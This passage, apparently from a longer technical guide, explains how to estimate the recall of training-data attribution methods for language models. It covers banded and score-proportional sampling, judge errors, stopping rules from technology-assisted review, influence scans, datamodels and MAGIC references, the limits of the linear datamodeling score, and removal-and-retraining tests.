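
An auditor can get a better estimate by sampling more heavily where missed documents are more likely to be. This method, called stratified sampling, divides the documents into bands and samples each band at its own rate. Suppose the 30,000 highest-scoring documents outside the pool (the near band) contain 120 of the 160 missed documents, and the other 968,300 (the far band) contain 40. The auditor again makes 5,000 judgments.

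| Band | Documents | Judged | Each find counts as | Typical finds | Estimated influential documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 30,000 | 3,000 | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| Far | 968,300 | 2,000 | 484 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the 240 influential documents in the pool gives an estimated total of 360 and a recall of 56 percent for Method A, close to the true 50 percent. The estimate is weakest in the far band, where the sample contains no influential documents about 92 percent of the time. Even then, the band could contain up to about 1,450 of them. If the sample does contain one, it adds 484 to the estimated total and lowers the estimated recall to 24 percent.

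The banded sample also gives a weaker guarantee than the uniform one. To get a lower limit on recall, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the 5 percent chance of error between the bands and add the bands' upper limits on the number of missed examples. With 12 finds in the near band and none in the far band, those limits are about 210 and 1,790. The lower limit on Method A's recall is then only 9 percent at 95 percent confidence, compared with 24 percent for the uniform sample with no finds. Only judgments in the far band can limit how many missed examples it might contain, and the auditor made most judgments in the near band.

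Even for the estimate alone, 2,000 judgments in the far band are too few. The variance of the estimated total is approximately

$$\sum_b K_b\left(\frac{N_b}{n_b}-1\right)$$

where band *b* has *N*_b documents, of which *K*_b are influential and *n*_b are judged. The variance is lowest when the number of judgments in each band is proportional to the band's size times the square root of its influential share. In this example, that means about 1,170 judgments in the near band and 3,830 in the far band.

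| Way of spending 5,000 judgments | Standard deviation of the estimated total |
|---|---|
| Uniform sample | 178 |
| 3,000 near, 2,000 far | 143 |
| 1,170 near, 3,830 far | 114 |

The auditor doesn't know the influential shares in advance, but could guess them from a small pilot sample and then draw a fresh sample for the estimate. Researchers face similar choices when they estimate how much harmful content a filter misses. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) compares ways of setting the bands, dividing the judgments and choosing the classifier that scores the comments. It first tests them on a labelled set of comments, revealing a label only when the procedure requires it, and then estimates recall for Reddit.

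Defining the bands with several methods' scores is better than using Method A's alone. If Method A gives low scores to a whole type of influential document, a near band based only on its scores would leave out that type too.

### Sampling in proportion to score

An auditor can give every document its own chance of selection instead of using bands. Aslam, Pavlu and Yilmaz (2005) did this for document search in *A Sampling Technique for Efficiently Estimating Measures of Query Retrieval Performance*. They sampled documents more often if search systems ranked them highly, then rescaled the judgments to correct for the uneven sampling. On TREC-8, with about 494 judgments per query, their estimates of the systems' mean average precision had a typical error of 0.004, compared with 0.036 for ordinary pools with the same number of judgments. The reference scores counted every document outside TREC's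 pools as irrelevant, so this test doesn't show how well the technique would count relevant documents that no system ranked highly.

An auditor can estimate a total most precisely by making each document's chance of selection roughly proportional to the square root of the probability that it is influential. A document that is 100 times as likely to be influential should be ten times as likely to enter the sample. Attribution scores aren't probabilities, and many are negative, so the auditor has to convert them first, for example by using the share of influential documents at each score level in a pilot sample.

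Very small chances of selection can make the estimated total unreliable. An influential document with probability π of selection adds about 1/π − 1 to the variance of the total. If just one of the 160 missed documents had a 1 in 100,000 chance, it would add nearly eight times as much variance as all 160 do under the best split between bands. The auditor would almost never draw it, so the total would usually be slightly too low, but if it were drawn, it would count as 100,000 documents. Some influential documents could have no chance of selection, and so never count, if the auditor excluded negative scores or the method had scored only part of the corpus.

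As a simple precaution, the auditor can draw half of the sample uniformly. With 2,500 uniform draws, every document outside the pool has at least a 1 in 400 chance of selection, so no find can count as more than about 400 documents. The auditor should also save each document's chance of selection when drawing the sample, because the estimator can't be calculated without it.

### When the judge makes mistakes

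Even occasional false positives can make estimated recall far too low. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1 percent of non-influential documents. In the far band's sample of 2,000, that produces about 20 false positives. Each counts as 484 documents, so together they add about 9,700 to the estimated number of influential documents. Method A's estimated recall falls from 56 percent to about 2 percent.

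Judging more documents doesn't solve this, because the expected number of imaginary documents stays at 1 percent of the band. Webber gives the same warning for document search. An error rate of 1 percent would be very good for an automatic judge, since the language model Abbasiantaeb and colleagues tested wrongly accepted 29 percent of irrelevant passages.

Retraining has this problem too. A two-sided test at the usual 5 percent level wrongly finds a positive effect for about 2.5 percent of documents that have none, which would add about 24,000 false positives in the far band. Keeping that number below ten would require a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. By the earlier formula, that takes about 3.3 times as many runs per document.

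Retesting only the documents that pass takes less compute. About 50 of the 2,000 would pass the first test by chance, about one of those would pass a second test with fresh seeds, and almost none would pass a third. But the retests need more seeds than the first test, because if each test detects a real effect 80 percent of the time, only about half of the influential documents would pass all three.

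If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, a formula can correct the count. Let *f* be the share of non-influential documents that the judge wrongly accepts, and *s* the share of influential documents that the judge correctly accepts. The estimated true share is

$$\hat q = \frac{\text{share accepted} - f}{s - f}$$

This works tolerably well in the near band. With *f* = 0.01 and *s* = 1, the judge would accept about 42 of the 3,000 sampled documents, 12 correctly and 30 wrongly. The formula then gives a true share of 0.4 percent, or 120 documents in the band, which is correct. Chance variation in the number accepted would still typically move this estimate by about 65 documents either way.

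The correction fails in the far band, where the true share is only 0.004 percent. Suppose the auditor measures *f* on 2,000 documents known to be non-influential, and the judge wrongly accepts 20 of them. The true *f* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.5 percent, a difference of about 9,000 documents across the far band. The formula can also give a negative number of influential documents. It goes wrong if the judge makes more mistakes on the far band than on the test documents, and it is useless if *s* is close to *f*, because the judge then accepts influential and non-influential documents about equally often.

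False negatives do less damage. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that if a judge recognises at least a known share of the relevant items, dividing the upper limit on misses by that share keeps the limit valid. With a share of 80 percent, the limit of 599 from the uniform sample becomes 749, and the lower limit on Method A's recall falls from 24 to 20 percent. False positives outside the pool only make the recall limit more conservative, but those on Method A's own list raise its apparent recall, so the auditor should recheck those 200 finds first.

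### When to stop judging

Reviewers in lawsuits and medicine often have to decide when they have read enough documents. In technology-assisted review, software ranks the documents, people read them in that order, and their verdicts usually help improve the ranking. A stopping rule determines when the reviewers stop reading.

One common stopping rule uses a random sample of documents that people have judged before the review begins. After each batch, the reviewers check how many of the sample's relevant documents they have found, and stop as soon as that share reaches the target. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) show in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that this rule tends to stop too early, because the reviewers check many times and stop at the first good result, which may be due to luck. In their simplified example, with a target of 50 percent and ten relevant documents in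 the sample, the average recall at the stopping point is about 45 percent.

Lewis and colleagues instead fix in advance how many of the sample's relevant documents the reviewers must find. Suppose the sample contains 14 relevant documents and the target is 80 percent. If recall were still below the target, the chance of having found all 14 would be less than 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4 percent. The reviewers can therefore stop when they find the last of the 14, with at least 95 percent confidence that recall has reached 80 percent. With larger samples, they can stop before finding every relevant document in the sample.

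| Relevant documents in the sample | Number to find before stopping | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

A small sample can make a review far longer than necessary, because the last relevant document may be very hard to find. In tests on news articles, Lewis and colleagues simulated 100 reviews for each sample size. For one topic, the longest review was 14 times as long with 14 relevant documents in the sample as with 30.

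An attribution auditor could use the same rule to choose the length of a method's list. The auditor would judge random documents from the whole corpus until 14 influential ones had been found, then check where the method ranked them. A list long enough to include all 14 would have a recall of at least 80 percent, with 95 percent confidence, and the auditor wouldn't have to judge the rest of the list. In the running example, finding the 14 would take about 35,000 judgments. A single false positive among them could make the list hundreds of thousands of documents longer, since a document with no influence could be ranked almost anywhere. Lewis and colleagues warn that one error in judging documents can have large consequences when a rule requires finding every document in the sample.

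Reviewers also sometimes draw a sample from the unread documents and stop if it contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, they read further and draw a new sample. Repeating the test makes it likely that one of the samples will contain nothing relevant by chance. In the running example, a sample of 5,000 contains no influential document 45 percent of the time, so an auditor who drew up to three such samples would have about an 83 percent chance of getting one without any influential documents.

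The auditor can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance, or by planning a set number of checks and dividing the allowed error between them. With three planned checks, an auditor who finds nothing in the sample could certify a recall of only 19 percent for Method A, compared with 24 percent with a single check. The auditor also can't use the same judgments both to improve an attribution method and to certify the improved version, so Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend drawing a fresh sample to certify it.

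Other rules are designed to stop sooner, but lack the same guarantee. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) fits a model to estimate the number of relevant documents, and stops later when that estimate is uncertain. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam, 2025) trains one model to decide when to stop for several recall targets.

Some recent work drops the recall target. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, studied reviews of medical tests in which the reader only wants to know whether a test is accurate enough. One of their rules stops the review when the 95 percent confidence interval for the test's accuracy lies entirely on one side of the required level. For false positive rates, the rule led to the same conclusion as the full evidence in 97 percent of 135 cases,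 although the reviewers had found only 31 percent of the relevant studies on average. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) bases stopping on the value of the decision that the documents will inform.

An attribution audit can end early for the same reason. The pool shows that Method A's recall is at most 83 percent. A developer who needs 90 percent can reject Method A's list without sampling, while one who needs 70 percent still has to sample outside the pool.

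### Averaging over queries

An auditor who wants to know how well a method works in general can average its estimated recall over many queries. Aslam and colleagues note that averaging over TREC's usual 50 queries greatly reduces the variance of their estimates. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that every query shares. If all 50 queries resembled the running example, their average estimated recall would be close to 59 percent instead of the true 50 percent.

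It is better to add up the finds and the estimated totals across queries, then divide once. Over 50 such queries, Method A would have found 10,000 influential documents. The estimated total would average 20,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,260, so the recall estimate would usually fall between 44 and 57 percent. Pooling the queries this way gives more weight to those with many influential documents, and it provides little information about any one query.

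With retraining, the auditor can use the same 5,000 documents for every query, since each retrained model can be tested on all the queries. But some documents may influence many queries, like the conversation that Li and colleagues' gradient methods kept ranking first. Drawing or missing such a document would shift many of the estimates in the same direction, so averaging them would help less.

The auditor also has to keep the queries whose samples contain no finds. In their experiments, Yilmaz and Aslam redrew any sample that contained no relevant document. In the running example, doing this outside the pool would raise the average estimated total from 400 to about 530, because it would discard the 45 percent of samples that contain no finds, and those samples lower the average.

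### Warning signs in a recall estimate

A reader should be suspicious of an audit that describes its sample only by a margin of error. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises legal software vendors for describing a random sample of 2,400 documents as having a "margin of error of ±2%". That margin applies to the share of the collection that is relevant, while the margin for recall can be several times larger. In the running example, a random sample of 2,400 documents from the corpus would contain about one influential document, far too few to estimate recall.

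A high recall estimate from a small sample is also suspect. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search have an incentive to judge fewer documents, because they are then less likely to find something they missed. A sample of 500 from outside the pool would contain no influential document 92 percent of the time, and Method A's estimated recall would then be 83 percent. Reporting the lower confidence limit, which would be only about 3 percent, would show how uncertain that estimate is.

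The reader should also check how much the estimate depends on any one verdict. If removing a single find from the far band would change recall from 24 to 56 percent, that document needs a second test before anyone relies on either figure. The judging should also be blind, as it is for a pool. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* warns that when judges know or can guess the earlier verdicts, the recall estimate could be off by any amount in either direction.

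## Using influence functions and random-subset retraining as references

Sampling takes so many training runs partly because each judgment tests a single document. An auditor can instead estimate every document's influence at once, treat those estimates as the truth, and measure other methods' recall against them. The estimates can come from applying an influence function to the whole corpus or from retraining the model on many random subsets of the data. Researchers have built both kinds of reference, but no published study appears to have used either to report another attribution method's recall on natural text, so this use is still a proposal.

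### An influence scan of the corpus

The auditor scores every document with the most accurate influence method the budget allows. Documents that score above a threshold form the reference set, and the recall of a method that uses less compute is the share of this set that it returns. The same scores can test a shortcut such as a word-overlap filter, by showing how much of the reference set the filter would discard.

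To avoid scoring their whole corpus with EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues (2023) could either filter for sequences that shared distinctive words with the query and score only those, or score a random part of the corpus. They estimated that for most queries, a random scan of about 5 million sequences would find ten as influential as the filter's top ten, and they then scanned at least 10 million. This comparison doesn't measure the filter's recall, because it doesn't count the influential sequences that the filter removed.

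The scans also showed that, for most queries to the 52-billion-parameter model, the 500 highest scores among 5 million followed a power law, so very high scores were rare but far more common than under a bell curve. On a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. If the million-document corpus had the same distribution, a perfect method that returned 10,000 documents would have an influence-weighted recall of only 12 to 52 percent, and one that returned 1,000 would have less. Grosse and colleagues suspect that influence is more concentrated than this, because random errors inflate the total when only positive scores are summed.

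### Scanning part of the corpus

A method can't return a document that it never scored. If *U* is a random sample containing a fraction *f* of the corpus, and the retrieved set *R* comes entirely from *U*, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|R \cap S|}{|S|}\right] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|U \cap S|}{|S|}\right] = f$$

A scan of 5 percent of the million documents would include about 20 of the 400 influential ones, so even a perfect method would have a recall of about 5 percent. The limit on influence-weighted recall also averages 5 percent, but it can vary much more. If one document accounts for half of the influence, the limit is about 52 percent when the sample includes that document and 2.5 percent when it doesn't.

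This limit doesn't show up in hit rates, because a hit requires only one supporting passage. If 40 passages support a fact, a random 5 percent of the corpus contains at least one of them 87 percent of the time.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) scored a sample of 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) for two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used a sample because ranking all the training data for one query takes about as much computation as training the model. With a training set of a trillion tokens, a sample of that size would limit expected recall to 0.25 percent.

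The researchers found the answers to 55 percent of the smaller model's factual questions in the 500 highest-ranked documents, and to 30 percent of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For mathematical reasoning questions, the figures were 7 percent and zero. They concluded that the models reasoned using general procedures they had learned instead of looking up answers.

They also acknowledge that the models may instead have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. They consider this unlikely, partly because documents that influenced one question tended to influence others of the same type. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they also found answers to individual steps in sampled documents that ranked below the top 500. These are good arguments about which kinds of documents matter, but they don't show how many influential documents were outside the sample. For factual questions,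 influence varied more from document to document, so the results depended more on which documents were sampled.

In their tests on facts, Sindlinger and colleagues partly avoided the problem by adding every known relevant sentence to their random sample of 5 million. The limit then applies only to influential sentences that nobody had already identified.

A random sample can still give a fair estimate of a method's recall on the full corpus if the auditor shortens the method's list in proportion. For example, the top 1,000 of a million documents would become the top 50 of a 5 percent sample. With about 20 influential documents in the sample, the estimate would typically be off by about 11 percentage points, even if the reference identified all of them correctly.

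### Documents that the reference scores near zero

If an influence scan gives an influential document a score of zero, that document is left out of both the numerator and the denominator of recall, so the result doesn't show that it was missed.

In the running example, 200 of the influential documents state the answer and another 200 only make it more likely. Suppose the scan correctly identifies the documents that state the answer but gives the others scores near zero.

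| | Found, stating the answer | Found, making it more likely | Recall against the scan | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 150 | 50 | 75% | 50% |
| Method B | 160 | 0 | 80% | 40% |

The scan puts the two methods in the wrong order. Pooling can't reverse their order on a single query if both methods contributed to the pool and the judgments are correct. A gradient method that uses less compute would probably share some of the scan's errors, which would make its measured recall too high.

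Several choices in existing scans could produce such gaps. Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues calculated influence only through the models' feed-forward layers, not the attention layers. Grosse and colleagues also usually skipped sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, although they didn't know whether the scores were errors or real effects.

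"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" reports that influence fell to nearly zero when a training sequence contained the query's key phrases in the opposite order, and interprets this as a limit on how the models generalise. It's also possible that the influence method failed to detect a real effect. The scores alone can't rule that out, but retraining without those sequences could.

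### How accurate the scores are

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the model would respond to a change in one example's weight if it stayed close to its trained parameters. They didn't test it against retraining, which would have taken too much compute and which influence functions are known to match poorly. EK-FAC matched the response function better than plain gradient similarity did, on several small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. So it approximates a local effect fairly well, but the effect of removing a document and retraining could be different. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the usual corrections that make the Hessian invertible also move the scores away from the leave-one-out effect.

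Mlodozeniec and colleagues partly defend influence functions. They prove, without assuming a convex loss, that differentiating through a long enough training run gives the same result as influence functions, except for changes in directions where the loss is flat. They also find that influence functions predict shifts in the distribution over training runs better than they predict a single run with a fixed seed. An auditor should therefore compare a scan with effects averaged over seeds.

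The approximation to the Hessian matters too, though sources disagree on how much. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) reports that going from EK-FAC to the simpler K-FAC accounted for about 60 percent of K-FAC's error after 10 passes through the training data and 41 percent after 1,000. However, Sindlinger and colleagues used K-FAC because EK-FAC hadn't clearly improved attribution in their tests.

Assuming the wrong optimiser can cause larger errors. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied methods that follow an example's effect through the later training steps. These methods usually assume plain gradient descent, while most language models are trained with AdamW. For a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.16 to 0.33 with the real effects of leaving an example out of one step and repeating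 the rest of the run. Accounting for AdamW raised the correlation to between 0.28 and 0.67, and it was highest at the lowest learning rate.

Even a rank correlation of 0.67 is low for a reference. If the real and estimated effects followed a joint normal distribution with that correlation, only about a quarter of the true top 1 percent would be in the estimated top 1 percent. Influence has heavier tails than a normal distribution, so the real overlap could be quite different. Still, a moderate correlation doesn't guarantee a complete reference set.

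### Regression on random subsets

Retraining on random subsets avoids approximating the Hessian or the optimiser. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained image classifiers on many random subsets and recorded each classifier's output on the query. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the output from which training examples were present:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(v(A_j) - \theta_0 - \sum_{z \in A_j}\theta_z\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{z}|\theta_z|$$

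Here *A*ⱼ is the *j*th of *m* subsets, *v*(*A*ⱼ) is the output after training on that subset, and θ_z is the estimated effect of example *z*. The right-hand term penalises non-zero effects, which sets most effects to exactly zero. This kind of regression is called LASSO. The examples with positive effects can serve as the reference set.

For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small training images, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers on subsets containing half the images. Training each one took 17 seconds on one A100 processor, or about 59 processor-days for all of them. Ilyas and colleagues used the same classifiers for every query, and the outputs they predicted had a correlation above 0.99 with the average outputs of newly trained classifiers.

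Because the effects are averages over half-size subsets, copies of a document get small effects, and the penalty might set those to zero.

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also varies the size of the subsets. In one of its poisoned datasets, removing up to half the data at random left the wrong prediction unchanged, so individual examples showed an effect only in smaller subsets. For each run, the method picks an inclusion probability *p* from a range and includes each example with that probability. It then estimates an example's average marginal effect, which is its effect averaged over these subsets. If *p* is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this average is the Shapley value.

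To give each value of *p* equal weight, the regression codes an example as 1/*p* if it is present and −1/(1 − *p*) if it is absent, apart from a constant. Lin and colleagues prove that the total error in the estimated effects is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{k \log N}{M}}$$

where *N* is the number of training examples, *k* is the number with a non-zero effect, and *M* is the number of runs. The number of runs therefore grows in proportion to the number of influential examples but only slowly with the size of the corpus. In their experiments, *M* was between 8 and 48 times *k* log₂ *N*. With a multiplier of 16, the running example would take about 130,000 runs. Expanding the corpus to the 365 million passages of C4 would add only 43 percent, but having 4,000 influential documents instead of 400 would multiply the number of runs by ten.

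The auditor doesn't know *k* in advance, and it may not be small. Fitting a few strong effects is reasonable for a poisoned model, but Grosse and colleagues found that influence in language models was spread over many sequences. With too few runs, LASSO would set many weak but real effects to zero, and the reference would again leave out part of the influential set.

### False finds and measured recall

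A regression with more examples than runs can easily pick out examples that had no effect. To control this, Lin and colleagues add a "knockoff" for every real example, a fake variable that follows the same random pattern but played no part in training. They set negative effect estimates to zero, then subtract each knockoff's estimate from the real example's. An example with no real effect is equally likely to have a positive or a negative difference, so the number of large negative differences indicates how many of the large positive ones are probably false. If 100 examples have a difference above some threshold and 5 have one equally far below zero, about 5 percent of the 100 are probably false finds. They set the threshold to keep this share below a chosen level.

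Knockoffs control precision but not recall. Lin and colleagues measured precision and recall by planting poisoned data and then explaining the wrong predictions it caused. The table shows some of their results, with the number of runs calculated from their formula.

| Data | Candidates | Poisoned | Runs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Poison Frogs attack | 4,960 images | 10 | 980 | 96% | 100% |
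| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images | 50 | 12,500 | 97% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10, warm start | 50,000 images | 50 | 18,700 | 98% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49,970 images | 20 | 2,500 | 95% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, warm start | 49,970 images | 20 | 15,000 | 99% | 65% |
| Amazon reviews, warm start | 1,000 users | 11 | 2,600 | 99% | 97% |

In a warm start, each run fine-tunes the full model on a subset instead of training from scratch. This takes less compute, allowing more runs, which may explain part of the higher recall. Some poisoned images may have had no effect on a given query, in which case recall measured against the planted set is too low.

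With a recall of 54 percent, the regression finds about 27 of the 50 poisoned images. If an auditor used those 27 as the reference set, a method that found only them would appear to have a recall of 100 percent, the same as a method that found all 50.

Grouping the data can reduce the number of runs. Lin and colleagues divided 300,000 reviewers into 300 groups, identified the influential groups, and then used the same runs to find influential reviewers within them. With 1,500 runs they found about 60 percent of the poisoned reviewers at nearly 100 percent precision, while the ungrouped version had found none. An auditor could group a web corpus by site, but might miss a group whose helpful and harmful documents cancel out.

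### Differentiating through the training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate influence almost exactly without regression. They fix the initial parameters and the order of the data, then differentiate the query's loss backwards through every training step to find how the loss depends on each example's weight. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, the scores predicted the effects of removing random 1 percent subsets of the fine-tuning data with a rank correlation of 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. The predictions were less accurate when more data was removed, because the scores describe the effects of small changes to the full dataset.

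Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. That is far less than 300,000 runs, but 500 queries would take as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this compute by differentiating combinations of queries. With 50 backward passes for 500 queries, the rank correlation was 0.34 for an image classifier and 0.39 for a small language model. Full MAGIC, with 500 passes, reached 0.91 and 0.995.

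MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which slightly changing an example's weight changes the result predictably. One way to achieve this is to start measuring a few hundred steps into training, but then the scores leave out the effect of data used before that point.

Long training runs are a bigger obstacle. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to a language model with 86 million parameters, trained from scratch for 30,518 steps. The gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent with each step backwards, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 45 percent of the scores overflowed. Limiting the gradient's size prevented the overflow, but the scores then had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.22 with retraining, close to chance. The method worked well over short stretches, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 on four windows of 100 steps in a model with 152 million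 parameters.

Even accurate scores applied to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text after changing the seed, batch size or optimiser, the rankings had a correlation of at most 0.09. An auditor who uses MAGIC as a reference should therefore test other methods on the same run, or average MAGIC's scores over many runs. Broader patterns were more stable. For instance, worked arithmetic examples were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and most harmful blocks.

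### Why the linear datamodeling score isn't recall

The correlations for MAGIC are linear datamodeling scores (LDS), a standard measure of attribution quality defined in *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023). To compute the LDS, researchers retrain the model on random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and predict the query's output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over queries. Estimating it takes about 100 to 500 retrained models.

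Researchers can calculate LDS without knowing which examples are influential, so it may seem like a substitute for recall. But it depends on *squared* effects. Suppose effects add up, the corpus is large, and average scores and effects are close to zero. Chen and colleagues show that the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual outputs is then approximately

$$r \approx \frac{\sum_z s(z)\,e(z)}{\sqrt{\sum_z s(z)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_z e(z)^2}}$$

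where *s*(*z*) is the attribution score and *e*(*z*) is the true effect.

Consider a corpus of a million documents in which 10 have an effect of 1, another 90 have an effect of 0.1, and the rest have none. A method gives the 10 strong documents a score of 1 and everything else a score of zero. The squared effects add up to 10 for the strong documents and 0.9 for the weak ones, so

$$r = \frac{10}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10.9}} \approx 0.96$$

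The corresponding rank correlation for random halves of the corpus is about 0.95. But the method found only 10 of the 100 influential documents, a recall of 10 percent. Its influence-weighted recall is 10/(10 + 9), or 53 percent.

Other methods can have a low LDS and high recall on the same corpus:

| Method | LDS | Recall | Influence-weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only the 10 strong documents | 0.95 | 10% | 53% |
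| Scores only the 90 weak documents | 0.28 | 90% | 47% |
| Scores all documents, with small random errors | 0.30 | 100% | 100% |

The last method's errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, which is small enough that all 100 influential documents still rank at the top. But when the scores are added up over half a million documents to make a prediction, the combined errors outweigh the signal and greatly lower the method's LDS.

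On a small test corpus, a method can miss influential documents without lowering its LDS at all. If the corpus contained only the 100 influential documents and every subset had exactly 50, a subset with fewer strong documents would always have more weak ones. The number of strong documents would then determine the output exactly, so the method that scored only the 10 strong ones would have a perfect LDS of 1.

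An auditor can still use LDS to check whether a reference predicts the results of retraining. But a high LDS doesn't show that the reference is complete, and a low one doesn't show that its top documents are wrong.

### Cost and assumptions

The table compares these references with pooling and sampling in the running example. The first two rows assume that the auditor judges documents by retraining and that 16 runs per document are enough.

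| Approach | Training runs, or equivalent compute | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Pool from two methods | 27,000 | The methods together found nearly all influential documents |
| Random sample of 5,000 outside the pool | 80,000 more | The judging test has almost no false positives |
| Influence scan of the whole corpus | About 1 per query | No type of influential document scores near zero |
| Regression on random subsets | About 130,000 for all queries | Few documents are influential, and their effects show up in the chosen subsets |
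| MAGIC | 3 to 5 per query | Training is smooth and stable, and only one run matters |

Recall figures from different references aren't directly comparable because the references measure different effects. Retraining without single documents measures leave-one-out effects, regression measures average effects over smaller datasets, and influence scans and MAGIC measure the effect of small changes in a document's weight.

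For a large language model trained once, only the influence scan and MAGIC are at all feasible, and MAGIC doesn't yet work reliably over a full training run. Regression is more practical for fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, where each run is short.

An influence scan is safer as a guide to sampling than as ground truth. The auditor can add the scan's top documents to the pool and use its scores to set the sampling bands. Documents that score zero then still have a chance of being sampled, so the recall estimate can account for influential documents the scan missed.

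## Removing the attributed examples and retraining

An auditor can also test a method's whole list at once by deleting every document on it, retraining the model, and checking whether the model still gives the answer. LDS also uses retraining, but it removes random subsets of the training data rather than the documents a method lists.

Testing the whole list takes far fewer runs than testing documents one by one, because removing a large group usually has a large effect. Suppose removing any one of Method A's 200 influential documents lowers the answer's probability by 0.1σ, where σ is the standard deviation between training runs. Confirming that effect for one document takes about 1,570 runs per arm. Removing all 200 documents would lower the probability by 20σ if the effects were additive. Even if overlap between the documents reduced that to 2σ, four runs per arm would be enough.

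### Running the test

Deleting any 1,000 documents changes a model slightly, so the auditor also trains models without 1,000 random documents and compares the two groups. The random documents should resemble the listed ones. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) matched each removed sentence with a random one of the same length and similar average word frequency. For one grammatical pattern, accuracy was 73.6 percent with the full corpus, 76.5 percent after the random removal, and 64.2 percent after the influential sentences were removed. The loss was therefore 12.3 points compared with the random removal, but 9.4 points compared with the full corpus.

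Dai and colleagues also used one set of test items to choose the sentences and another to measure the damage, so a list that only fitted quirks of the first set would have no advantage. And they checked that the damage was specific to the pattern the sentences were chosen for. Removing those sentences lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3.

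*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* runs the test separately for each of 100 query images that a classifier labels correctly. For each image, it removes the top-ranked training examples and retrains. It then counts how many of the 100 images the new classifiers get wrong. It removes only training images from the query's own class, because some methods favour that class whatever the image shows.

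### What the result can show

If the retrained model still gives the answer, the list may have missed influential documents. In the earlier example with five copies of a document, removing four of them would change nothing. But a fine-tuned model may also have learned the answer in pretraining, and removing fine-tuning examples can't undo that. Even a model trained from scratch can still guess a common answer such as "USA".

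An auditor can screen out some of these queries in advance. *IAEval* (Gu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a pretrained model five times, each time on 100 random training examples, and discarded every test example that at least four of the models got right. Almost any training data would have produced those answers, so asking which examples were responsible makes little sense.

If the model stops giving the answer when retrained without the listed examples, but still gives it when retrained without randomly chosen ones, the list contained something the model needed. The list may still be incomplete. Suppose the query asks where a company's founder was born, one document names the founder, and another gives the founder's birthplace. Removing either document stops the model from giving the answer, so a list with only one of them passes the test with a recall of 50 percent.

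The size of the drop generally depends on how the documents combine. Suppose 400 documents contribute equally to an answer, so they all have the same Shapley value, and a list contains 200 of them. The list's recall is 50 percent in every row of this table.

| How the answer depends on the 400 documents | After removing the 200 listed ones |
|---|---|
| Its probability is proportional to the number present | The probability halves |
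| It appears if at least 100 are present | Nothing changes |
| It appears if at least 300 are present | The answer disappears |

Real methods can also do well at removal and badly at recall. On CIFAR-10, removing the images that TRAK ranked highest changed almost as many predictions as removing those chosen by the methods that *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* proposes. In a separate test on the same dataset, the researchers planted 50 tampered training images per class, each with a small pattern in one corner and a false label. TRAK's top 50 contained 0.9 percent of the planted images it should have found, no better than a random choice. The two tests used different queries, so the results don't contradict each other.

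### Training on the list alone

The reverse test is to train only on the listed examples and see whether the behaviour appears. Together, the two tests distinguish cases that removal alone can't.

| | Behaviour appears after training on the list alone | Behaviour doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour remains after removing the list | The list is one of several sources | The list is irrelevant, or only part of a source |
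| Behaviour disappears after removing the list | The list is enough, and the rest of the data isn't | The model also needs something outside the list |

In the founder example, training on one document alone would fail, so the auditor would know that the list is incomplete. But a list can pass both tests and still miss influential documents. Suppose a behaviour appears whenever at least 10 of 15 interchangeable documents are present. A list of 10 is enough to produce the behaviour, and removing those 10 leaves only 5, which is too few, but the list's recall is only 67 percent.

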